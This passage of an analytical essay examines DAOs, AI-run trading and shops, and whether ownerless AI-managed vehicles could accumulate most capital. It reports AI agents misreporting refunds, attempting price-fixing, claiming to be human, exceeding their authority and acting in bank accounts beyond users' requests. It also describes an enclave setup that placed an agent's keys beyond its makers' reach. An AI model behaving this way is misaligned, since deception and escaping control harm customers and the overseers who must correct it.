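| Ordinary DAO | Token holders | Mostly large holders and delegates | Token holders, within limits set by the code |
| Nonprofit treasury | Nobody, if members cannot share it even at closure | Token holders | Token holders, within the law |
| DAO holding most of its own tokens | The outside holders | The outside holders, unless the DAO's tokens can vote | The same |
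| DAO whose holders have lost their keys | The holders or their heirs in law, nobody in practice | The code | Nobody, short of changing the ledger |
| DAO whose tokens another DAO holds | The people at the end of the chain | Whoever controls the other DAO | The same |

A nonprofit treasury can still make its members richer. Uniswap uses its new fees to destroy UNI tokens, much as a company might spend its profits buying back and cancelling shares. The holders get no dividend, but their tokens should become more valuable. The uniform act for ordinary nonprofit associations also allows members, in some cases, to share an association's property when it closes. A DAO treasury is ownerless in the way a charity is only if the DAO's rules forbid both of these ways of benefiting members.

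A DAO's own tokens work much like treasury shares when the DAO holds them. In data from Pahari and colleagues, ResearchHub's treasury held almost 80% of the DAO's tokens, so the people who held the rest were entitled to everything. People would lose their claim only if no tokens remained outside the treasury.

Company law stops a company from voting its own shares, but whether a DAO can vote its treasury's tokens depends on its code and customs. Pahari and colleagues found one DAO, ENS, whose treasury tokens could vote. Uniswap's DAO lent out the votes of 12.5 million treasury UNI, almost a third of the quorum, in 2022 and 2023, when too few holders were taking part. A later proposal on Goverland would take those votes back, since turnout has risen to about 75 million UNI. If a DAO's treasury held most of the votes and a program cast them, the program could keep itself in power, as the directors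 of Iwai's self-owning company could.

If enough token owners lose their keys, nobody can spend a DAO's treasury. Suppose a DAO has 100 tokens and a quorum of 20. If the owners of 81 tokens lose their keys, the remaining 19 tokens can never pass a proposal. Those owners still have a legal claim, but neither they nor a court can make the contract pay. If the DAO's programs keep collecting fees, the treasury will keep growing beyond human control, but the money will sit unused.

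Holding a DAO's tokens through another DAO mostly shifts control to the second DAO. Curve, a trading service, gives the most votes and income to people who lock up their tokens for four years. Many prefer to hand their tokens to Convex, which has its own governance tokens. Convex keeps the votes and now controls 53% of the voting power in Curve, but it passes on the income, less a fee, so the income still reaches people. Two DAOs that held each other's tokens would lack a human beneficiary only if neither had outside holders, as with Bayern's pair of LLCs.

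### Would AI systems organise as DAOs?

In *Moai*, published by the crypto exchange BitMEX, co-founder Arthur Hayes argues that AI systems will do business through DAOs instead of companies. He reasons that investors trust a company because a court can punish the people who run it. Courts could not punish an AI system that had copied itself to computers in many countries, so investors could not rely on its promises. They would insist on smart contracts, which pay out automatically and produce accounts that anyone can check.

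His example is PoetAI, an imaginary AI system that sells poems. It issues tokens, sells 20% of them to investors and keeps 80%. It pays out 75% of its profits to token holders and reinvests the rest. Changing these terms requires votes from 95% of the tokens, so the investors can block a change that would cheat them. If PoetAI borrows and breaks the terms of the loan, a contract automatically transfers some of PoetAI's tokens to the lenders.

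On a profit of $100, PoetAI would pay out $75, but $60 of that would come back to it. The investors would get $15, and PoetAI would have $85 to spend. The investors would be the only people with a claim on its wealth, but with 20% of the votes they could never make it pay out more. Hayes's design therefore gives the AI control without removing the human beneficiaries. He also assumes that nobody owns PoetAI, because a developer who held its keys would control the money.

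Hayes is right that code can enforce some promises without a court, as Uniswap's treasury payments show, and AI agents can already hold wallets. But code can do this only for assets on the blockchain, and Hayes accepts that a business partly outside it would not be safe to invest in. PoetAI would be such a business, because it needs training data and computing power from ordinary companies. A smart contract cannot verify whether the data arrived or was any good, and the blockchain does not record debts that PoetAI has run up elsewhere.

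He also exaggerates how helpless the state would be. A government could make it very difficult for an AI system to do business without destroying every copy of it. It could act against the companies that rent the system computers or exchange its tokens for dollars, much as the court in the Ooki case ordered a website shut without finding everyone behind the DAO. Investors also can't be certain that the code will determine the outcome, since The DAO's investors got their money back only because people overrode its code.

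Uniswap's DAO has moved in the opposite direction from Hayes's prediction. It registered with a state and set aside $16.5 million, mostly for lawyers and taxes. Its members wanted protection from personal liability, which would matter less to an AI system with no assets of its own to lose. But they also wanted a legal entity that could sign contracts, and PoetAI would need one to enforce an agreement with a data supplier in court. PoetAI could use an LLC for this and still keep its money on a blockchain.

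## Funds and businesses operated by AI agents

PoetAI is imaginary, but AI agents already trade with real money, manage shops and have crypto wallets associated with them. Their makers sometimes call them owners or founders. To test such claims, it helps to ask separately how much of a manager's work the AI does and who is entitled to the money. The answers give three levels of machine operation:

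1. **Software trades under human managers.** A program chooses investments, while people run the fund, set its limits and can overrule it.
2. **An AI agent runs a business for a human owner.** The agent does a manager's ordinary work, such as choosing stock, setting prices and hiring, and the owner keeps the profit. Mike's software-run pizza place belongs here.
3. **An AI agent runs a vehicle on which no human has a claim.** Bayern's memberless LLC would belong here if its founder had given up his right to payouts.

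If Bayern is right, removing a company's human owner takes only legal paperwork, and the program left in charge could be very simple. But a simple program would probably lose the company's money, so companies without human owners could hold much wealth only if AI agents are capable enough to replace human managers and run a business well.

### Funds that let software choose

Investment funds reached the first level long ago, and a few say that AI makes their decisions. AIEQ, an exchange-traded fund launched in 2017, used IBM's Watson system to pick American shares and then returned much less than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Sentient Investment Management, a hedge fund that advertised trading without human intervention, closed in 2018 after managing outside investors' money for less than two years. In 2024 Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge fund firms, started a fund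 of about $2 billion that relies mainly on machine learning, though its staff still oversee the risks.

In all three funds, human investors were entitled to the gains and a human-run firm was responsible for the software. A lawsuit in London showed why the firm's responsibility matters. The Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li had let the firm Tyndaris trade for him with an AI system called K1, which lost more than $20 million in one day in February 2018. Li sued Tyndaris for about $23 million, claiming that it had exaggerated what K1 could do. He could sue Tyndaris because it had sold him the service, whereas K1 had no money and owed him no duty.

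### Language models that trade

In October and November 2025, the research firm Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a live trading contest between language models. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade crypto derivatives on an exchange where anyone could watch their accounts. The models could borrow money to make larger bets. Every few minutes, a program sent each model the latest prices and its current positions, and the model replied with its orders, which nobody had to approve.

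| Model | Result after about 17 days |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $43,000. The contest was too short to separate skill from luck, especially with borrowed money. A trader who borrows to hold ten times his own stake gains or loses 30% of that stake when the price moves 3%, and crypto prices often move that much in a day. Newer models have also replaced all six. In a second round, on US shares, an experimental version of Grok was the only model to finish with an overall profit, but that round lasted only about two weeks.

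Nof1 supplied the money, chose the market and wrote the instructions, so Alpha Arena stayed at the first level even though no human placed the trades. Customers of the crypto exchange Coinbase can now make a similar arrangement. SiliconANGLE reports that a customer's AI agent can trade from a separate portfolio or from the customer's main balance. The customer might ask for a single recommendation, or give the agent an investment idea and let it trade on that idea. The gains and losses belong to the customer either way.

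### Anthropic's office shop

A shopkeeper makes more varied decisions than a trader and has to deal with customers who want things for free. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, to test whether a Claude model could run a shop. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment.

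A Claude Sonnet 3.7 model, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Andon Labs employees filled the shelves and posed as the wholesaler in their dealings with the model.

Claudius lost money. According to Anthropic, when a customer offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It once claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

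Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The shop added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and it rarely had a week with a loss. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure of checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which helped much less. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Cash also made arithmetic mistakes. In one message it set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far, and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64.

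The two agents had particular trouble with the law and with the limits of their own authority. They were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to call the AI manager, a prankster persuaded Claudius that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to take back control.

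Those people also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and sorted out disputes with customers. Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no way to pay for things itself, so it needed a human's permission for every purchase. Claudius was therefore not fully in charge of the shop, and Project Vend came close to the second level but did not quite reach it.

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test a machine in their newsroom. They quickly manipulated the agent, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). The newspaper reported free snacks, a free PlayStation and a loss of more than $1,000. This was a harder test than most shops face, since few customers try to bankrupt a shop. But people would have a much stronger motive to manipulate an AI-run company with a lot of money than the reporters had.

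### A simulated year and a real boutique

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine. In the second version, the model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000.

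Claudius had been too generous, but Opus 4.6 made some of its money dishonestly. It told customers it had sent refunds when it had not, and in a version with competing machines it tried to fix prices with its rivals. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. A human owner who discovered this in a real shop could change the instructions or close the business, but nobody inside a memberless company would have that power.

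In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*.

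This is a clearer example of the second level than Project Vend, because the agent manages human employees and has much wider discretion over the business. It has not always used that discretion well, as the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) indicates. These reports all date from the shop's first weeks, too early to know whether it can cover its rent and wages for long.

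Andon Market's website describes the shop as "AI-owned" and gives Luna's title as "Owner". But Blooloop reports that Andon Labs signed the three-year lease before handing the space over to Luna. If the shop fails, the landlord can claim unpaid rent from Andon Labs but not from Luna. Claudius was likewise told that it was the owner of a vending machine, at the start of the instructions Willison quotes in *Project Vend*. Such a title may affect how a model behaves, but it doesn't transfer any property.

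### Manfred and the tax form

On 1 May 2026 ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that an agent called Manfred had formed its own company. Griffin (2026), in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, quotes its developer, Justice Conder, as saying that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had done this autonomously before. ClawBank said that Manfred had obtained an employer identification number (EIN) from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and had an insured bank account and a crypto wallet.

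An EIN is a tax number that the IRS gives to companies, sole traders, trusts and the estates of dead people. Getting one does not create a company, which requires a filing with a state. Two long articles about Manfred, BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* and one in Claw Times, don't name the state or cite a filed certificate, so their readers cannot look the company up.

The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) also require every applicant except a government body to name a "responsible party", who must be a natural person. This is the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, or has effective control over it. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* adds that an applicant cannot name a stand-in who has little or no control over the assets.

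ClawBank's announcement therefore means that either the form named a person, whom the IRS then regards as controlling the company, or the form broke the rules. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to crypto developers, makes the same point even though its article celebrates Manfred.

Manfred reportedly got the number within seconds. The IRS normally issues numbers immediately to people who apply online, so this does not show that an official considered the case and accepted an AI founder. IRS instructions require online applicants to have a valid taxpayer number, so the application probably carried a person's number. Filling in the form does not make software the owner of the company, just as it would not make an accountant's assistant the owner of a client's company.

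The articles differ on who signed the founding documents and who owns the company. BlockEden.xyz writes that no human signed them. Claw Times writes that the law allows an AI agent to form a company if a human co-signs at the start. It also writes that this LLC belongs to the agent, which is almost certainly wrong, because a program is not a legal person and cannot be a member of an LLC.

Manfred's company most likely belongs to Conder or to a company he owns. He built ClawBank through Fraction Software LLC, of Kent, Ohio. If he is the only member of Manfred's company, the IRS by default ignores the company for income tax, and he reports its profits on his own return. Neither article identifies who first put money into the wallet or cites a document that would establish who owns the company.

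| Claim about Manfred | What supports it |
|---|---|
| An AI agent can fill in the forms | Other companies sell similar services |
| Manfred completed every step without a human | The developer's word |
| The company has an EIN and a bank account | The developer's word, though both are plausible |
| The company belongs to Manfred | Nothing, and the law is against it |

Other services that let AI agents form companies are more open about the human's role. In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, an AI agent files the company's papers in Delaware and applies for the EIN. Before the agent can start, the founder has to give a separate identity service a social security number, a driving licence and a selfie. A listing on the software directory ClawHub offers an LLC that an agent operates and a human "sponsor" legally owns, though ClawHub has flagged the listing as suspicious. Fortune (2026) reports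 that Delaware's proposed AI company would also have an owner, a single member that is either a person or an entity.

On this evidence, Manfred reaches the second level at most, and only if it runs a business. It had not started its planned crypto trading when it announced the company. BlockEden.xyz predicted that AI agents might form a thousand companies within a year. The IRS issues each responsible party no more than one EIN a day, so a single developer could account for at most 365 of them.

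### Truth Terminal's wallet

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that became known for owning a cryptocurrency fortune. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, trained it partly on conversations between AI models and gave it an account on X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. In October an anonymous user created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on the bot's posts, and people sent some of it to a wallet associated with the bot. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, its price soared, and within weeks the wallet's holdings were worth more than $1 million on paper.

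The wallet's holdings are public, but Ayrey had the keys and made the transactions. He also reviewed Truth Terminal's posts. The bot could make requests, but it could not spend anything from the wallet without his agreement.

The wallet's value was also less secure than it looked, because most of it was in joke coins that people had sent as gifts, and a large, quick sale of a joke coin pushes down its price. The bot was very successful at attracting attention, but this did not require it to manage suppliers, wages or debts.

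Ayrey has described a nonprofit, the Truth Collective, that would hold Truth Terminal's assets until the law lets AI systems own property. If nobody could take the money out of that nonprofit, it would have no owner, like a charity, but people would still run it. Truth Terminal has therefore come closer than Manfred or Luna to having no human with a claim on its assets, but it has much less control over its money than Luna has over the shop's stock.

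| Case | What the AI decides | Who provides or holds the assets | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run investment funds | Which assets to buy and sell | Human investors, through a firm | First |
| Alpha Arena | Every trade | Nof1 | First |
| Project Vend | Stock and prices, with a human check on purchases | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Just short of the second |
| Andon Market | Stock, prices, suppliers and hiring | Andon Labs | Second |
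| Manfred | Unclear beyond the paperwork | Probably Conder or his company | Second at most |
| Truth Terminal | Its posts, which a human reviewed | Ayrey, with a nonprofit planned | Below the second, because a human controls the money |

None of these cases reaches the third level.

### What people still do

Banks want to know which person is behind an account. Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* explains that the slow process of opening an account used to establish this. AI agents can now do most of the paperwork, but services such as Meow still check a human's identity first. In October 2026, International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Accessing U.S. Bank Accounts Without Their Approval* reported that American banks were resisting agents that used customers' accounts without the banks' permission. Some agents appeared to have done more than the customers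 had asked. An agent can avoid banks by using a crypto wallet, but landlords and employees mostly want to be paid in dollars.

Legal defence is harder to hand over to an AI agent than banking. A company in an American court generally needs a licensed lawyer to represent it, and the lawyer needs a client who can decide whether to settle. Andon Labs can make that decision for Luna's shop, but a memberless company would have only its operating agreement to guide it.

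An agent also needs a model and a computer to run it on. Claudius and Luna use Claude models, which Anthropic can change or withdraw. An agent could avoid this dependence by using a model that anyone may download, but whoever rented it a computer could still switch that computer off.

Engineers have come closest to removing people from control of a wallet's keys, known as custody. In October 2024 developers at Nous Research and Flashbots put an agent called tee_hee_he inside a secure part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. The agent generated its own passwords and keys there, so its makers could not post from its X account or spend from its wallet for a fixed period, after which they had arranged to regain access. Without that arrangement, they could still have switched the machine off, but the money would have been stuck in the wallet, like the funds in a DAO treasury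 whose token holders have lost their keys.

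## Why vehicles that pay nobody might grow fastest

AI agents manage very little money today, and people still own the businesses that these agents run. But a small pool of assets can become a large one if it grows faster than other assets for long enough. Pueyo (2018) argued in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that companies without owners would grow faster because they would not have to pay out any of their profits.

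### Pueyo's argument

Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, compares competition among companies to natural selection. His argument has four steps:

1. A company grows mainly by reinvesting its retained earnings, the profits it keeps.
2. Dividends and interest paid to households reduce what it keeps.
3. A company with "no effective ownership", or one that other companies own, can cut those payments to zero.
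4. Such a company outgrows its rivals, so companies like it eventually hold most of the capital.

He adds up all the companies in an economy and writes their retained earnings as

RE = F_E(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| RE | Retained earnings of all companies in a period |
| F | What companies produce from their inputs |
| E | The natural environment, which affects how much they can produce |
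| R | Natural resources |
| L | Labour |
| K | Capital, including intelligent machines |
| w | Wages |
| i | Dividends and interest paid to households on each unit of capital |
| δ | Depreciation, the rate at which capital wears out |
| g | Taxes paid to governments, less anything governments pay back |

Suppose companies own $1,000 billion of capital and produce $300 billion a year. They pay $150 billion in wages and $20 billion in taxes, and spend $50 billion replacing worn-out equipment, which leaves $80 billion. If they pay households a 4% return on the capital, or $40 billion, they keep $40 billion and their capital grows by 4%. If they pay households no return, they keep all $80 billion and their capital grows by 8%.

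Payments between companies cancel out in this equation, so a ring of companies with no outside shareholders has an i of zero.

In Pueyo's account, the one service owners perform is deciding which companies get capital. He thinks software is making them redundant, and points out that automated systems already accounted for between half and two thirds of US share trading. This is weak evidence, because much automated trading consists of executing orders quickly or profiting from tiny price differences, which doesn't involve deciding whether a company deserves the money for a new factory.

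Pueyo presents all this as a thought experiment in which superintelligent AI has removed almost every technical limit and governments barely interfere with markets. Under those conditions, he compares people who live on company profits to parasites, which in nature feed on organisms that process information better than they do. He expects competition to make such an arrangement unstable.

### Owned companies can also keep their profits

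A company can have owners and still pay them nothing. Amazon grew for more than 25 years without paying a cash dividend, and Berkshire Hathaway has paid only one, in 1967, since Warren Buffett took it over. A shareholder who needs money can sell some shares to another investor, which takes no money out of the company.

Paying no dividends does not appear to be a decisive advantage. Charities have been free to retain their surpluses for centuries, yet they have not driven out ordinary companies. Many hospitals and universities are charities, but charities are rare in most other industries, including steelmaking and supermarkets.

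Selling shares requires a buyer, however. If people as a group sell shares to cover living costs, the shares end up with whoever spends less than they earn. Pueyo's argument is therefore stronger when applied to investors than to companies. An ownerless trust has no living costs, so it could use all its income to keep buying shares in companies that people own today.

### How long it would take

Suppose people own 99% of all assets and ownerless vehicles own 1%. Both earn the same return, r. People spend 3% of their wealth each year, so their wealth grows at r − 3%, while the vehicles spend nothing and grow at r. After t years, the ratio of ownerless to human wealth is

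(1/99) × e^(0.03t)

The return cancels out because it raises both sides equally. The ownerless sector holds half of all assets when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln(99)/0.03, or about 153 years.

More generally, the ownerless share depends on the gap between the two growth rates. That gap is the difference in returns plus the difference in spending.

| Assumption | Growth gap per year | Ownerless share after 100 years | Time to reach half |
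|---|---|---|---|
| Same return, people spend 3% | 3 points | 17% | 153 years |
| Vehicles earn 5 points more | 8 points | 97% | 57 years |
| Vehicles earn 3 points less | None | 1% | Never |
| Same return, but vehicles give away 5% | −2 points | 0.1% | Never |

The last row resembles an ordinary American private foundation, which must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year. That is a larger share than the people in the example spend. An ownerless sector that spent only about 1% a year, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2024, would need about 230 years to reach half.

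The 57-year case is much less plausible than the 153-year one. A small fund might beat other investors by five points for a decade, but a sector that owns half of everything cannot do so by picking better investments, because its own results make up half the average.

Starting at 1% is also a generous assumption. If the world's private wealth is roughly $500 trillion, 1% is $5 trillion. A single $5 billion vehicle would start at 0.001% and, with a growth advantage of three percentage points a year, would take about 384 years to reach half of all private wealth.

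### The most patient investor

Economists have studied a similar contest between savers since 1928, when the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested that a society whose members differed in patience would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this. In a steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

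Saving lowers the return on capital. Suppose one household will keep its wealth invested for a return of 2% a year, while all the others want at least 4%. The patient household goes on saving until capital is so plentiful that it earns only 2%. At that return the others spend their wealth and eventually run out.

These results need the strong assumptions that households live forever, nobody can borrow, and one household is more patient than all the rest. Becker left open whether an economy would ever reach the state he described. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that if people foresee all future prices and can adjust their saving continuously, the economy would reach that state, and the most patient household would own everything after a finite time.

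When people instead make their decisions once per period, the result does not always hold. Mitra and Sorger describe one published example in which impatient households never run out of capital permanently, and another in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out. The result can also fail when people with no wealth keep entering the economy. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin find that less patient people in such an economy may keep some capital permanently.

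A patient owner can still lose out to an impatient one who invests better. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models capitalists who each own one firm and can expand it only from its own earnings. An owner's survival depends on her firm's return multiplied by her discount factor, the weight she gives next year's consumption relative to this year's. For example, a patient owner with a discount factor of 0.99 and a firm that turns $1 into $1.03 scores about 1.02. An impatient owner with a factor of 0.96 and a firm that turns $1 into $1.08 scores about 1.04, so she drives out the patient one.

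Blume and Easley had found something similar for investors in 1992. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) summarises the result. An investor whose strategy gives her share of wealth the highest expected growth rate eventually owns everything. One way to achieve this is to save a larger fraction than anyone else and judge the odds correctly. A vehicle that pays nobody automatically meets the saving condition, but it still has to judge the odds.

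Paying dividends can also make a company fragile. Blume and Easley's survey describes work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A vehicle that never pays out can build a bigger reserve and might outlast more profitable rivals.

### Patient philanthropists

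Some donors already try to use patience in this way. *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) analyses two donors who support the same cause, one more patient than the other. In the simplest outcome, the impatient donor pays for everything until their money runs out, while the patient donor invests. The patient donor then pays for everything.

Trammell's formulas also help interpret the 3% in the two-sector model. In one standard case, a household spends a fraction of its wealth each year equal to its rate of impatience, whatever return it earns. A household that spends 3% therefore acts as if it values next year's benefits about 3% less than this year's.

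Trammell calculates that if impatient donors control most of the money for a cause, a small donor who is unusually willing to wait would give up nearly their whole budget to escape a legal minimum on spending. The American 5% rule is such a minimum, but it does not apply to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor can recommend grants later. In 2021 two US senators proposed requiring those funds to spend sooner.

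But patient donors want to spend their money eventually. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* points readers to the Patient Philanthropy Fund, set up by the charity Founders Pledge, and warns that such options carry their own risks. A fund that never spent anything would do nothing for its cause, so these donors are only limited evidence that people would endow vehicles that only accumulate money.

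### Managers with nobody to answer to

The model's assumption of equal returns may not hold when managers answer to no owners. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers tend to waste "free cash flow", the cash left after a company has paid for every project worth doing. They could give it to shareholders, but keeping it lets them expand the company, which brings them more power and often more pay. His main example was the American oil industry, which became rich when oil prices rose in the 1970s. Oil companies kept drilling for oil that was expensive to produce and bought unrelated businesses. Mobil, for instance, bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores.

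Jensen thought debt and hostile takeovers would force managers to pay out the cash. An ownerless vehicle can borrow, but nobody can take it over. If poor investments reduce its annual return by three percentage points, it loses its entire advantage in the model. Denmark's foundation-owned companies have avoided this problem, but they have human boards, and many have outside shareholders.

Software might not spend money on a bigger office, but it can waste money in other ways. Some AI agents have given away stock and ordered too many candles. Competition would eventually shrink the worst-run vehicles, but this could take a long time because a vehicle with large reserves and no owner to close it can survive many bad decisions.

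An ownerless vehicle can avoid most of this waste simply by buying a low-fee index fund that holds shares in thousands of companies. It would earn roughly what other shareholders earn without running anything, and human investors and boards would monitor the managers on its behalf. This makes the 3% gap more believable than for a conglomerate run by software, but it gives the vehicle little control over what the companies do. The strategy also stops working if ownerless index investors come to hold most shares, because few people would be left to monitor managers.

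A vehicle might earn a little more by being patient. In *The Perpetual Corporation* (2012), Schwartz argued that companies should invest as if they will exist forever, since the law allows them to. Such an investor can buy assets that are hard to sell or have volatile prices, because it can wait for a good time to sell. Schwartz names mortal managers and shareholders as obstacles to investing this way. A memberless company run by software would have neither, though its model and computers would still need replacing.

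### Growing without outside investors

An ownerless vehicle cannot sell ordinary shares without acquiring human owners. Suppose it has $10 million and a business that returns 20% a year. If it reinvests everything, it needs about 25 years to reach $1 billion. A rival with the same idea could raise $1 billion from shareholders in its first year and take most of the market before the vehicle had quadrupled in size.

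An ownerless company can borrow, but lenders want it to have enough of its own money to absorb losses, and the interest also goes to households unless the lender is ownerless too. In an industry that needs huge investments early on, a company that can sell shares has a clear advantage.

Outside investment weakens the first step in Pueyo's argument. Blume and Easley found that competition favours the most profitable firms when firms can fund themselves only from retained earnings. Once firms can raise money from investors, their growth depends on which investors back them, and an optimistic investor may keep an inefficient firm alive. A company that pays large dividends but has a plan investors like could outgrow one that retains all its earnings.

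The vehicle could still grow by buying shares in the companies that win. Its growth would then depend on patient investing, and it would have no special advantage as a business.

### Families who also reinvest

The richest people are much harder to outgrow than the average person. A family with $100 billion that spends $100 million a year is spending 0.1% of its wealth. An ownerless sector that competed only with such families and started with 1% of their wealth would take about 4,600 years to match them.

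Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect families like this to own nearly everything once AI and robots can do all work. They point out that rich people tend to save more and can earn higher returns by hiring better managers and buying into private companies. According to the economist Thomas Piketty, whose work they build on, America's largest university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. An ownerless vehicle could also earn higher returns by being large, but that would give it no advantage over an equally rich family.

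Families also divide their wealth among heirs, some of whom spend it, and governments tax it when an owner dies. A 40% estate tax once every 30 years costs about 1.7% of the wealth a year. An ownerless company doesn't pay this tax because it has no owner whose death would trigger it.

But rich families can use trusts to control spending and reduce estate taxes. Trammell and Patel also suggest that AI could let people control their descendants' wealth more completely, or that some people might never die. A family that used AI this way would be almost as patient as an ownerless vehicle and would have much better access to outside capital. If the most patient investor ends up with the capital, that investor could well be a family trust.

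### Wages and falling returns

The two-sector model leaves out saving from wages, so it overstates how fast the ownerless sector gains share. If people's wealth is five times their annual wages and they save a tenth of those wages, their savings add 2% to their wealth each year, and they run it down by only 1% a year instead of 3%. At that rate, the ownerless sector takes 460 years to reach half. It could take longer, because new savings add a larger percentage to people's wealth as that wealth shrinks relative to their wages.

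In Becker's economy, a vehicle that never spends keeps adding machines as long as they earn more than the cost of replacing them, so the net return eventually falls to zero. The vehicle then owns all the capital but has no income left after depreciation. Everything else the economy produces goes to workers as wages, which are higher because of the added machines.

That outcome depends on people still being needed for production. Trammell and Patel explain that a worker's third hammer adds less than the first two, since he has only two hands. This is why more capital has usually meant lower returns and higher wages. If robots can use the hammers and build more robots, extra capital remains useful and its owners' share of income approaches 100%. People then have no wages to save from, while an owner who reinvests everything can keep accumulating capital.

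Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, expects returns to fall over time. In his model, AI moves income toward capital owners, who save a large part of it, and their saving lowers the interest rate. Lower returns slow the growth of both sectors in the simple model, but they don't change the ownerless share if people keep spending 3% of their wealth. Lower returns would also make waste more serious, since a vehicle that loses three percentage points a year to bad decisions can survive on a return of 6% but not on a return of 2%.

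Pueyo's argument is therefore strongest after full automation and rather weak before it. Trammell and Patel make no prediction about when that will happen.

### Taxes

Tax could give ownerless vehicles an advantage or remove an advantage they already have. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines a program that prepares tax returns for people on low incomes. If nobody can trace its owner, the program may pay no tax on its profits, so it can charge less than its competitors and gradually replace them. Fagan also discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's warning that people might renounce ownership of their AI systems to use them tax-free.

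The tax advantage comes mainly from hiding from tax authorities, because a registered company owes corporation tax whether or not it has shareholders. A registered company without owners escapes only the taxes that shareholders pay on their dividends and gains. If shareholders receive a 2% dividend and pay a fifth of it in tax, avoiding that tax saves 0.4 percentage points a year. American trusts that keep their income can be taxed more heavily than people, since they reach the top federal income-tax rate of 37% at about $16,000 of income. Charities escape most of these taxes, but many must follow spending rules in exchange.

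Fagan thinks the law should give untraceable AI systems to whoever first takes control of them, with bounties for systems not otherwise worth capturing. The new owner would pay tax on the system's income, and the system would no longer grow as an ownerless vehicle.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) offers a useful comparison, although its owners are foreign companies rather than ownerless vehicles. It simulates a country that pays foreigners about an eighth of its output each year for AI. Without a tax that reaches those payments, foreigners come to own about 70% of the country's capital. If the payments rise as automation spreads, the foreign share approaches 100%.

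A wealth tax on the country's residents doesn't stop this, because the new owners live elsewhere. Taxing the payments at their source slows it considerably. Wossnig stresses that these results depend on his assumptions, but the mechanism would be the same for an owner with no country of residence. In the two-sector model, a 3% annual tax on ownerless wealth would stop the sector's share from growing.

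### Who would buy the output

Companies that pay people less and less still need buyers for what they produce. Pueyo says they would buy from one another. Machine makers and mines, for example, would sell to each other, and each would expand so that the other could expand too. He says this investment "would serve no purpose" except growth.

An economy could in principle run with companies buying most of its output. If people receive enough to buy only $20 of every $100 of output, companies have to buy the other $80 as machines, buildings and materials. They will do so only while they expect the investment to pay. If they lose confidence, people cannot afford to make up the difference, and companies will be left with unsold goods. Pueyo himself says it is unclear whether an economy in which each company maximises its own growth would also grow fastest as a whole.

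Ownerless vehicles would run short of customers only after they had become very large, because a sector with 1% of assets can sell to the people who own the other 99%. A lack of demand could therefore limit their eventual size, but it would not prevent them from getting started.

### Why anyone would endow such a vehicle

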